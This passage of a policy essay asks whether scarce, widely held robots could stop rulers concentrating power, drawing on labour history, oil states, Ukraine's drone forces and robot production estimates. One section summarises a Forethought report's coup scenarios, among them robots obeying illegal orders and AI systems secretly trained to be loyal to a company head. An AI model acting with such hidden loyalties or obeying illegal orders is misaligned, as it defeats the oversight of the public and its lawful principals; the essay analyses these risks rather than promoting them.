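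Scarcity therefore helps only people who can leave or refuse. The scarcity argument about robots has the same problem. The more a ruler needs the robots that citizens control, the more he stands to gain by forcing citizens to hand them over. Spreading robots among citizens would give the citizens bargaining power only if they had a way to refuse that he could not easily overcome.

When workers are scarce, employers can also find ways to do without them. Jedwab and colleagues describe how English landowners turned from crops to sheep, which need much less labour, and more than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500. The timing is uncertain, because Domar could not find an expansion of sheep farming in the wool export figures for the first century after the plague. In *Labour Scarcity and Productivity*, Marczinek (2026) studies a later plague, which struck northern Europe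 in the 1710s, and finds that the affected regions moved into exports that relied more on capital. Their populations recovered within four decades, but the change in exports lasted for almost a century.

### Riots, strikes and the vote

Workers who could not leave could still threaten to revolt. Around 2000, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy on this threat. They argued that poor people can organise on a large scale only occasionally, so the danger to the elite soon passes. A frightened elite can promise lower taxes or more generous poor relief, but everyone knows it might break the promise once the crowds go home. The right to vote is harder to take back, so offering it is more likely to prevent a revolution.

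In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) tested this theory on the Swing riots. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers across much of rural England burned barns and smashed threshing machines, which had taken away some of their winter work. Britain held an election just before the riots peaked and another just after. The second was in effect a referendum on reforming Parliament, because the House of Commons had passed a reform bill by only 302 votes to 301.

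Aidt and Franck counted how many of the 2,818 recorded riots took place within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each extra riot nearby raised the share of seats won by reformers by about 0.47 percentage points. On this estimate, the riots would have lifted the reformers' average share from 42.9% to 48.1%. It actually rose to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck describe the riots' effect as about half of the increase, though by these figures it is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large. One of these used the distance by road from the village in Kent where the riots began, because the unrest had spread along the roads.

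Two further checks support the idea that fear changed votes. The riots did not predict how well reformers had done in the earlier election, so lasting differences between places are unlikely to explain the result. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no measurable difference, so the effect seems to have come from seeing the violence at first hand. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats led to reforms in Africa too, much as Aidt and Jensen found in Europe.

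But the rioters did not get the vote. Fear of the poor had helped to extend it to people who were much better off. The Great Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to town householders with property worth at least £10 a year and to county tenants who paid at least £50 in rent. The electorate grew from 2–3% of England's population to 4–6%, but farm labourers were still excluded. The Whigs, who passed the Act, had also put down the riots by force.

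Reform had other causes besides fear. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied how members of Parliament voted when the bill passed by a single vote. They found that peaceful campaigning and mass support played an important part, and that some members backed the bill because their counties would gain seats.

The Swing riots are also weak evidence that rulers yielded because they needed workers. Farm labourers had little bargaining power because work was scarce, and landowners feared them because they could burn barns. Belgium's general strikes are a better example. In April 1893 a general strike, along with some deadly clashes, pushed parliament into giving all adult men the vote, although men with property or education got extra votes. A second general strike in 1902 demanded equal votes and failed. Belgian industry needed its workers as much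 in 1902 as in 1893, so a strike could put pressure on the government but did not guarantee concessions.

Industrial workers were better placed to try to limit their rulers' power than the scattered, illiterate peasants in Borretti's example. Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy and the welfare state may have flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because the new economy drew workers into cities and made it worthwhile to educate them.

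### Governments that live on oil

An oil-rich government can raise money without most of its people working. A small workforce, often partly foreign, can produce most of the country's exports, and the government can fund itself from the proceeds instead of taxing wages. If rulers share power because they depend on workers, oil should make them less willing to share it.

The political scientist Michael Ross found this pattern in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Oil exports were associated with more authoritarian government, and not only in the Middle East. So were exports of other minerals, but not farm products, which fits the theory because farming usually employs far more people than oil extraction. Ross found some evidence for several explanations. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, and it pays for larger security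 forces. An economy built on oil may also grow without the changes in education and work that help people to organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia might have remained a monarchy without any oil, so comparing it with Denmark tells us little about how oil affects democracy. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and in some of their tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

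Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil wealth did make a move to democracy less likely after governments took control of their oil industries. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, so rulers had less of it to spend. This reply is convincing because the theory is about oil money that reaches the ruler. But it supports a narrower claim than "resource curse" suggests. Oil seems to help existing dictatorships survive, and there is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

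Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the idea to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that once AI can do most jobs, governments and companies will get their income from AI systems instead of from people, and so will have less reason to invest in people. In Carvalho's worst case, elites would similarly have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, which made sense when they needed skilled workers, and no reason to support a basic income for people replaced by machines.

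The comparison with oil may understate the danger in one respect. Oil revenue replaces the taxes that a government would otherwise collect, but the government still needs teachers, engineers and police. AI combined with robots might replace both the taxes and the staff. The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because the Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care, subsidised energy and well-paid government jobs, partly to keep them content. But these citizens have little say over who governs them, and a generous income from AI could leave people in the same position.

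The Gulf also has many people whose work the state badly needs. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and they do most of the work. They have very little political power because the government can deport them and, for many years, most could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model would predict this, since these workers had such poor alternatives.

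### People whose labour is not needed

Trammell and Ho reply to such fears that rich countries already support the old and the disabled. They also explain how such support could last even if nobody needed the recipients. If one rich person cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him pay. Each keeps contributing because the rest would punish anyone who stopped.

They are not fully convinced by this themselves. The same reasoning would apply if there were no taxes and rich people refused to deal with anyone who failed to give money to the poor. That arrangement could also last forever in principle, but they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. The wealthy might renegotiate it among themselves, or a shock might make them stop expecting each other to pay.

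Pensioners are a poor test of what would happen to people whom nobody needed. They vote in large numbers and own a lot of property. Workers also have a stake in pensions, because they have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. Disabled people who have never been able to work are a better test, since they are fewer and usually poorer. Rich countries do support them, though often ungenerously, so economic usefulness is not the only thing that protects people. But disabled people also live among a working majority who know that they or their children could become disabled.

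Supporters of Trammell and Ho's reply could say that this majority protects pensions and disability benefits by voting, and that people would still have votes after they lost their jobs. That may be so, but it is unclear whether the vote would last once most people could no longer back it up by withholding their work. Norway is the most encouraging case, because it was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has kept its elections and its welfare state. Yet most Norwegian adults still work, and taxes on their wages and spending provide a large part of the government's revenue, so the government has never been able to do without their work.

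## Would robots free a ruler from needing people?

The third step of the scarcity argument is that robots could end rulers' dependence on soldiers and workers. This could happen suddenly, if someone used machines to seize power, or gradually, without anyone planning it.

### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine the sudden route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. A coup normally requires human soldiers to cooperate. They argue that established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots would have no such loyalty unless someone designed it into them.

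In one of their scenarios, tension with a rival country leads an army to rush to replace its soldiers with robots. The head of state is already commander-in-chief, so he can justify insisting that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Later he gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out. Today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. An army that removed the operators would lose this check too, unless it accepted robots that could refuse orders from their commanders.

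A coup of this kind could happen long before robots replaced the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, as long as the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

Forethought describes three other ways to take power with military AI. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of AI, which would pass it on until secretly loyal systems controlled weapons. A hacker could take over many weapons at once if they shared the same flaw. Someone with automated laboratories and factories could build a private army, with no employees to report it. All three would require AI far more capable than anything available in early 2025, and the first two would also require a state that had already deployed autonomous weapons widely.

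Robots could then help the new ruler stay in power. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could replace even the people who had helped him. But if secret loyalties and hacking are real dangers, he would still have to trust whoever wrote and secured his robot guards' software, much as a sultan of Egypt had to trust the mamluks who killed him.

### Losing the checks gradually

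*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss of dependence that could happen without anyone plotting it. It argues that relying on human police, spies and soldiers restrains a government in two ways. First, if a government mistreats its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Second, units and individuals can refuse particular orders.

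Automation would weaken the first check because a smaller force has fewer friends and relatives among the public, and the second because fewer people would receive the orders. Kulveit and colleagues add that citizens have always had revolution as a last resort, and that AI might let a government predict unrest and stop it early. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million people. Software that reads messages and recognises faces could do much of that work with far fewer people. Automation would therefore weaken the coordination term in Borretti's formula as well as the other two.

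Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate. Rival states might be doing it, machines might be cheaper than officials, and a machine that stays under control does not take bribes or build its own following. Elections could continue throughout, and voters might not notice losing their leverage, because each change could look like an improvement in public services.

Both accounts are predictions, since no state has gone through the whole process. The historical evidence that refusal restrains rulers is stronger than the evidence that fear of their own soldiers restrains them.

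### Can robots hold a country?

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that wars between great powers in recent centuries favoured governments with broad support, because fighting them took large armies and, later, weapons so expensive that only a willing population would pay for them. The author suspects that mass-produced smart weapons could break this link, because states could produce them without being popular and robots would follow orders that human soldiers might refuse. The author sees using robots this way as a larger-scale version of the old practice of recruiting enforcers from outside the population they control.

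A commenter objected that winning the war is easier than holding the territory afterward, which guerrillas can make not worth the effort. A modern economy produces little for a government whose people will not cooperate, and robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people to accept a government. The same applies at home, because a large enough protest can force a ruler to treat his own cities as occupied territory. The commenter guessed that governments lose such struggles 5% to 20% of the time, which would give a ruler good reason to offer concessions first.

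The reply was that a ruler with robots might not want the people's cooperation. If robots could dig the ore, run the factories and build more robots, he would need to control only the mines, factories and power stations. The objector answered that no practical number of robots could protect those sites from a truly hostile population, unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Another participant said the crux was whether he would be willing to do that.

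The two sides disagree about three things, and whether robots would free a ruler from needing people is the only one that is not a matter of fact. The objection assumes that a ruler's wealth still comes mostly from people's work, which is true now, but the reply is about a future in which it is not. As long as wealth depends on people's work, robot soldiers alone would not free a ruler from needing people. He would need robot workers too, because a population that could still strike would still have some power over him.

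The two sides also disagree about how well a ruler could defend a few valuable sites. Oil-producing countries offer some evidence. In the Niger Delta, militants who attacked pipelines and kidnapped oil workers cut Nigeria's output by roughly a quarter in the late 2000s, and in 2009 the government offered them an amnesty and monthly payments. During Angola's civil war, most of the oil came from offshore fields that the rebels could not easily reach, and oil revenue paid for the government's army for years. The objector is probably right that a ruler would struggle to defend sites with long pipelines, roads or power cables running through populated areas. A compact or remote site would be much easier to hold without anyone's consent, especially with robot guards, which don't need sleep.

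History gives little reason to rely on people refusing to kill for a ruler. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel able to shoot Jewish villagers. Only about a dozen of his roughly 500 men accepted at first. Robots would still make mass killing easier, because a ruler would not have to recruit killers or worry about which of them might talk. But the ruler might have other reasons not to do it, including foreign retaliation and his own conscience.

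Other commenters argued that concentrated rule would not last. A dictator surrounded by flatterers makes bad decisions, has to delegate to people who may betray him, and eventually dies. These are real weaknesses, but ordinary people would gain power from them only if the dictator's rivals needed their help.

### The people behind Ukraine's drones

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of how many people an army with robots still needs. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that drones cause about 80% of battlefield casualties and provide 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. Ukraine has also handed some of the infantry's work to drones, ground robots and sensors. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes sectors where at most 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front.

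But each drone needs a team. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a common type, wears goggles and steers by video from the drone's camera. RSI Europe, a drone manufacturer, advises that until swarm technology matures, flying six FPV drones at once takes six complete teams and extra coordination from a higher level of command. The teams also need at least one reconnaissance crew to find targets.

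Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* reports that about 80,000 members of Ukraine's armed forces took part in drone operations in 2026. Commanders and pilots estimated that 25,000 to 40,000 of them were pilots, so there were one or two other service members for every pilot. The country's specialist drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, was recruiting for about two non-flying jobs for every pilot's job.

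Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, lists 15 functions that people perform to support each drone pilot, including electronic warfare, surveillance, mine-laying and making explosives. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ukrainian battalions have their own workshops, where engineers repair and redesign drones. When Russian forces jam one radio frequency, the unit can often switch to another within hours. If the engineers stopped work, many of the drones might soon be useless.

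Drone forces are also adding people. Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026) reports the Ukrainian commander Robert Brovdi's estimate that Russia's drone forces grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by May, with a target of 168,000 by the end of the year. These are one side's estimates of its enemy, though another Ukrainian estimate from the spring is close to them. So far, drones have changed the jobs armies need people to do, and Ukraine's drone personnel are still a small part of a force that had about 880,000 members in early 2025.

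Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces have 2.5% of Ukraine's military personnel but account for 35% of the targets hit. Such a force is closer to Hume's picture of a sultan and his mamluks than to the mass armies of the world wars. A ruler who relied on one would need the loyalty of far fewer people.

### Replacing people who refuse

Ukraine has turned to machines partly because people have refused to fight. Livingstone reports the defence minister's figures from January 2026, when about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and around two million men were evading mobilisation. Many front-line units had only 50% to 60% of their intended strength. Ukraine also chose drones to help it fight a larger country. The men who stayed away did not stop the war, and their absence gave the army another reason to find substitutes, much as English landowners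 turned to sheep when farm workers became scarce.

The number of people per drone will probably fall. Some drones can already steer themselves over the last part of an attack, after jamming has cut the pilot's connection. Ground robots carried out 50% more tasks in March 2026 than in February, according to figures from Ukraine's commander-in-chief in Babel's *Syrsky* (2026). In the United States, ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes Pentagon software that would let one operator direct many kinds of unmanned vehicle at once, partly by voice. The Pentagon is choosing suppliers through a competition worth up to $100 million. If the software works in combat, each drone will no longer need its own team.

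Drone missions still depend heavily on skilled pilots. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success. But a beginner can learn to fly a combat drone in one or two months and handle most missions alone after about three more months under supervision. If pilots resigned, a ruler could replace them faster than he could replace most engineers.

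Ukraine's staffing may also overstate how many people a ruler would need to use drones against his own citizens. Its drone crews face an enemy that jams their signals, hunts their pilots and changes its methods every few weeks. Unarmed protesters can do very little of this, so a government could probably threaten them with fewer people per drone. To govern them, though, it would still need people to make arrests, question suspects and run prisons.

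### Plans for an American robot command

The United States is reorganising its armed forces around machines like these. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. The Pentagon is due to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

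For now, this means more jobs for people. The Pentagon wants new career fields in robotics, and the Army is adding drone and robotics specialists to all units that could use them, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The Army also plans to prioritise autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and mine-clearing machines, and to field them by fiscal year 2028.

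US policy does not require a person to approve each attack. War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official whose office rewrote the policy in 2023, calls this requirement a myth. For some weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, senior officials must carry out two extra reviews, one before development and one before use in the field. Although these reviews give a few officials a chance to object to a weapon, they do not preserve a soldier's chance to object to an order.

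Congress could object too. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days. But the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may need a new law. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in Congress looked uncertain in early December. Under the Pentagon memo's fallback, the defence secretary could delegate powers he already holds. Congress may therefore be able to limit the command but not stop it.

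### Robots in policing

Police have adopted robots more slowly than armies have. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot. San Francisco's board of supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but reversed the decision within days, after protests. New York police tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023. Human officers had to accompany it, and the police withdrew it after a few months.

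Police use drones much more widely, mainly to film events and to reach emergencies before officers do. A drone can help police identify everyone at a demonstration, which weakens people's ability to organise, but police still need officers to make the arrests, and those officers can stall or refuse.

### Who could still refuse?

Several groups of people could still stop or weaken an army of robots, but a ruler would have some way around each of them.

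| People | What they could do | How a ruler might get round them |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots and operators | Keep their machines on the ground | Train new ones, or put one operator in charge of many machines |
| Repair crews and engineers | Leave damaged machines broken and stop adapting them to jamming | Stockpile machines, or automate the repairs |
| Factory workers and parts suppliers | Stop making replacements | Buy abroad, or automate the factories |
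| Software developers | Withhold updates or disable the system | Have AI write the software |
| Communications companies | Cut the link between operators and machines | Build another network, or use machines that need no link |
| Commanders and officials | Decline to approve a weapon or pass on an order | Dismiss them, or give the machines orders directly |
| Infantry and police on foot | Leave ground unguarded and arrests unmade | Use ground robots, where these are good enough |

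Supply workers who went on strike could have an especially quick effect in a major war. By Molloy's figures, Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, so even a large stockpile would not last long. A ruler who used drones mainly to frighten civilians would lose far fewer and could hold out much longer against a factory strike.

A single company can weaken an army by cutting off its communications. In February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister persuaded Elon Musk to disable the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using. The Kyiv Independent reports that this damaged Russia's battlefield communications and its control of drones and ground vehicles. Russia began working on its own satellite network, which Brovdi expected to be much worse but still useful. The decision was Musk's, however, and ordinary Russians had no part in it.

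Most of the people in the table are specialists, and a ruler could pay them well and choose them for their loyalty. Their work may also make it harder for them to refuse orders together. The Serbian police who ignored orders in 2000 could see the crowd and their colleagues hesitating beside them. A drone pilot sees a target on a screen, often from several kilometres away, and a repair engineer may never learn what the repaired drone did.

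## How scarce are robots, and would they stay scarce?

A ruler who didn't need most people would still need many robots. The fourth step of the scarcity argument is that robots are limited in number, which is true today. But a factory owner can give away the first batch and keep making more.

### How many robots exist

The best figures cover industrial robots, which are mostly factory arms. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts reprogrammable machines that move along at least three axes. According to IFR's *New World Robotics Data* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 new ones in 2025, and 5 million were in use, 9% more than a year earlier. That is about one robot for every 1,600 people in the world. Even in South Korea, which has the most robots relative to its workforce, manufacturers employ more than nine people for each robot.

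Figures for other robots are rougher. The table combines production estimates from Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, with some typical prices.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double | Typical price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | $13,500 for a child-sized model |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months | from $1,600 |
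| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years | about $31,000 |
| Drones of all kinds | about 16 million | 2.7 years | a few hundred dollars for a simple FPV drone |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years | a few hundred dollars |

The humanoid is the G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives its price and says Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. The price for arms is a rough average. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, and dividing that by the 542,000 robots installed in 2024 gives about $31,000 each. A factory also has to pay for tools, safety fencing and programming.

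Growth in humanoid robots looks dramatic partly because it started from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière note that most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work, and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Military drones are already useful and numerous. Denain and Rivière put production of FPV drones at over 2 million a year. That must be a low estimate, since by Molloy's figures Ukraine alone used about 2.4 million drones in 2025.

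China has by far the most industrial robots. It had 2,027,000 in 2024, more than two-fifths of the world's total, and bought 54% of the new ones that year, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). An estimate in The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026) is that China installs about ten times as many as the United States. Chinese companies now outsell foreign makers of industrial robots in China. Two Chinese companies also lead in other kinds of robots: Unitree has about 40% of the world market for four-legged robots, and DJI dominates civilian drones.

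No government could give every household a useful robot today. The scarcity argument is about a later period, when there are enough robots for a ruler to depend on them but too few for him to ignore the ones he does not control. How long that period lasts depends on how fast production can grow.

### Which parts limit production

A humanoid robot moves each joint with an actuator. This usually contains a motor and a reducer, a set of gears that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière calculated how many robots the world's current output of each part could supply if robot makers bought all of it. Reducers set the lowest limit. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six of the first kind and four of the second. Both figures give a limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly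 30 times the number made in 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which would lower the limit.

This shortage probably won't last. Japanese companies have long led the market for precision reducers, but Chinese manufacturers are expanding quickly and accepting lower profits. Making these parts takes far less precision than making computer chips and doesn't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and they think it could grow ten- to thirtyfold if demand surged.

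Batteries are not a serious limit. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of them a year, and a million humanoids carrying two kilowatt-hours each would use a thousandth of that. Magnets are a bigger worry for countries other than China, which makes about nine-tenths of the strong rare-earth magnets used in compact motors. When China began requiring export licences for some of them in April 2025, Elon Musk said the rules had affected production of Optimus. *Embodied AI* reports that China's humanoid makers, in turn, rely on processors and software from the American company Nvidia. China and the United States can therefore each disrupt the other's robot production, but this gives leverage to their governments, not their citizens.

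### Scarce machines and concentrated factories

If one company or government owned every robot factory, scarcity would add to its power, because everyone else would depend on it for more robots. Distributing the existing robots among citizens would help only until newly made robots outnumbered them.

How soon that happened would depend on the size of new production relative to the existing stock. Suppose a government gave away all 5 million industrial robots and kept every new one. At 600,000 a year, it would need about eight years to match the citizens, even if none of its robots wore out. If output of humanoids, by contrast, doubles every six months, it quadruples every year, as in the series 1, 4, 16, 64, where 64 is about three times the sum of the earlier numbers. A government that kept a single year's production would then have about three times as many humanoids as it had given away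 in all the years before.

Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoid production will keep growing at this pace without a reason to buy the robots. If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. For drones, 100 to 200 million a year seems achievable to them, because workshops can make drones without specialised factories.

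These estimates rest partly on past emergencies. Before the Second World War, American production of fighter planes was growing by about 25% a year, and during the war it nearly tripled each year. Synthetic rubber suggests slower growth, because even with almost unlimited government money the United States needed four years to build the industry from near zero. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. An American car plant, however, could switch to making robots in six to ten months.

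The factories would not need many people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Some 40,000 workers could build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Each worker running the plants would account for at least 80 humanoids a year, not counting the people who make the parts. These workers could still refuse to build a ruler's army, but they would be a small group, and the ruler might replace them with robots they had already built.

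### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly left that possibility out. Forethought calls it an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories and more robots, so the supply of workers no longer limits growth. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human help, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. They discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits natural resources would set. Nobody has built a factory that works with atomic precision, so a weekly doubling is speculative.

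Binder's estimate is more useful for the earlier phases because it assumes no new technology apart from AI that can do human work and operate robots. He used US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He then estimated how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made and machines did all the work.

A version with only one industry shows how the calculation works. Suppose that each unit of yearly output uses up *a* units in materials and worn-out equipment, and that producing it takes a stock of *b* units of buildings and machines, including robots. The fastest possible growth rate is then

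g = (1 − a) / b

If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 1, both invented numbers, 0.7 units are left over each year for every unit of stock. The stock can then grow at a continuous rate of 70% a year, which doubles it in about one year. With many industries, calculating the growth rate also requires finding the mix of products that lets them all expand together, which John von Neumann worked out how to do.

Using the real tables, Binder found that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they were a small part of what the economy had to produce. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and because extra factories would have nobody to work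 in them.

Growth would be slower at first because today's factories make few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make more. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Investors would have a strong incentive to fund this. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, though this leaves out electricity and repair costs.

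### What could slow the growth

Raw materials seem unlikely to stop an industrial explosion. Mining is about 1% of output in Binder's automated economy, so even large increases in its costs would make little difference. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would still double in closer to two years than one.

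A shortage of one part could still cause more trouble than is apparent from these figures. The tables record purchases in dollars, so a magnet or a reducer counts for very little, even though a robot can't work without it. Factories can expand to end such a shortage, but the American rubber industry took four years to do so, which is a long time in an economy that is supposed to double every one or two years.

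Some jobs may also be too hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks. This assumes that they could and would do those tasks. If not, the people who could do them might limit a ruler's power more effectively than the owners of household robots could, since a strike by them could stop all other production.

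One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a LessWrong post about how fast an automated economy could grow, asked who would buy everything such an economy produced. Consumers might not be able to afford it, especially if robots had taken their jobs. The reader accepted that an arms race could absorb any amount of production but regarded this as a special case. That case matters most for concentrated power, because a ruler who wants to control people with robots does not need customers.

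The largest uncertainty is whether and when robots will be able to do nearly all physical work. Binder says only that this will follow once AI can do all remote work, which might happen in 2030 or 2050. His argument that such an AI could also control a robot is plausible, but building a chip factory or repairing a power station takes many kinds of physical skill, and robots have so far shown only a few. If robots prove able to do even part of this work, though, they could stop being scarce within a few years.

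### How fast equal shares could become unequal

Equal ownership would not last if some people's robots multiplied faster than others'. As an illustration, suppose that every person starts with one robot, and that a group of 1% of the people gains control of factories that quadruple its stock each year. Everyone else's stock stays the same. The group matches the rest of the population when

4ᵗ = 99

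which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln 4, or about 3.3 years. Its share of all robots would be about 4% after one year, 14% after two and 39% after three. For the first two years it might not look very dangerous.

More generally, if the group's stock multiplies by *A* each year and everyone else's by *B*, the time is ln 99 / ln(*A*/*B*) years, which depends only on the ratio of *A* to *B*.

| Group's yearly growth | Everyone else's yearly growth | Time until the group matches everyone else |
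|---|---|---|
| Quadruples | None | 3.3 years |
| Quadruples | Doubles | 6.6 years |
| Doubles | None | 6.6 years |
| Grows 2.5-fold | Doubles | 20.6 years |
| Quadruples | Quadruples | Never |

In the second row, ordinary citizens gain robots very quickly but still lose their majority in under seven years. A country that wanted to keep robots evenly spread would therefore have to share new robots as well as existing ones, perhaps by giving citizens a stake in the factories. It could also limit how many robots anyone may build.

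### Scarcity created by law

The most detailed proposal for a legal limit is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. Its main plan, Plan A, describes what the group thinks governments should do, which the group stresses is not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to build AI far more capable than people. They and other countries later restrict AI-run industry to monitored economic zones and let production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year.

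In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, or about one for every four people. Companies want so many more that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. That is almost seven times the price of the robot in Binder's example, so most of the cost of using a robot would come from the permit. At that price, 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion, about half of US GDP today.

A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox describes the limit differently, as one doubling of growth a year. The two figures may measure different things, because robot production could quadruple while the whole economy grew more slowly. Neither limit would keep people poor. A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in the scenario as saying that average real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, which works out to roughly 70% a year.

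The cap is mainly meant to stop countries from overtaking one another. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of the group's previous scenario, gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If the two started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years and could easily crush its rival. The monitored zones are also supposed to keep people from using new technology to make biological weapons.

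Even if countries stayed in balance, power could still concentrate among a few people within them. The limit of fourfold growth equals the growth rate in the illustration above, and a company or ruler with most of the permits could outgrow everyone else within the cap. Selling permits to the highest bidder would favour people who were already rich. In Plan A the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend, which gives people an income but no say over the machines. Giving every citizen equal licences, as 2050.earth proposes, would address this more directly, provided people did not sign them all away on long leases.

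Any cap would also need a definition of a robot. IFR's definition covers factory arms but would leave out most drones and self-driving excavators. A broader one might include tens of millions of vacuum cleaners. Companies would have a strong reason to build machines that fell just outside the rule, or to replace ten small robots with one large ten-armed machine. Binder expects automated factories to use tools fixed directly to robotic arms and many other machines that look nothing like people, which would make robots harder to count. A government could limit motors or computing power instead of robots, but an armed drone needs little of either.

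Dividing the cap between countries would be just as contentious. China has about four times as many people as the United States and installs about ten times as many industrial robots each year. The United States would be better off with equal caps, and China with caps based on current installations. A per-person cap would fall between the two, but the United States would still have to accept China having about four times as many robots.

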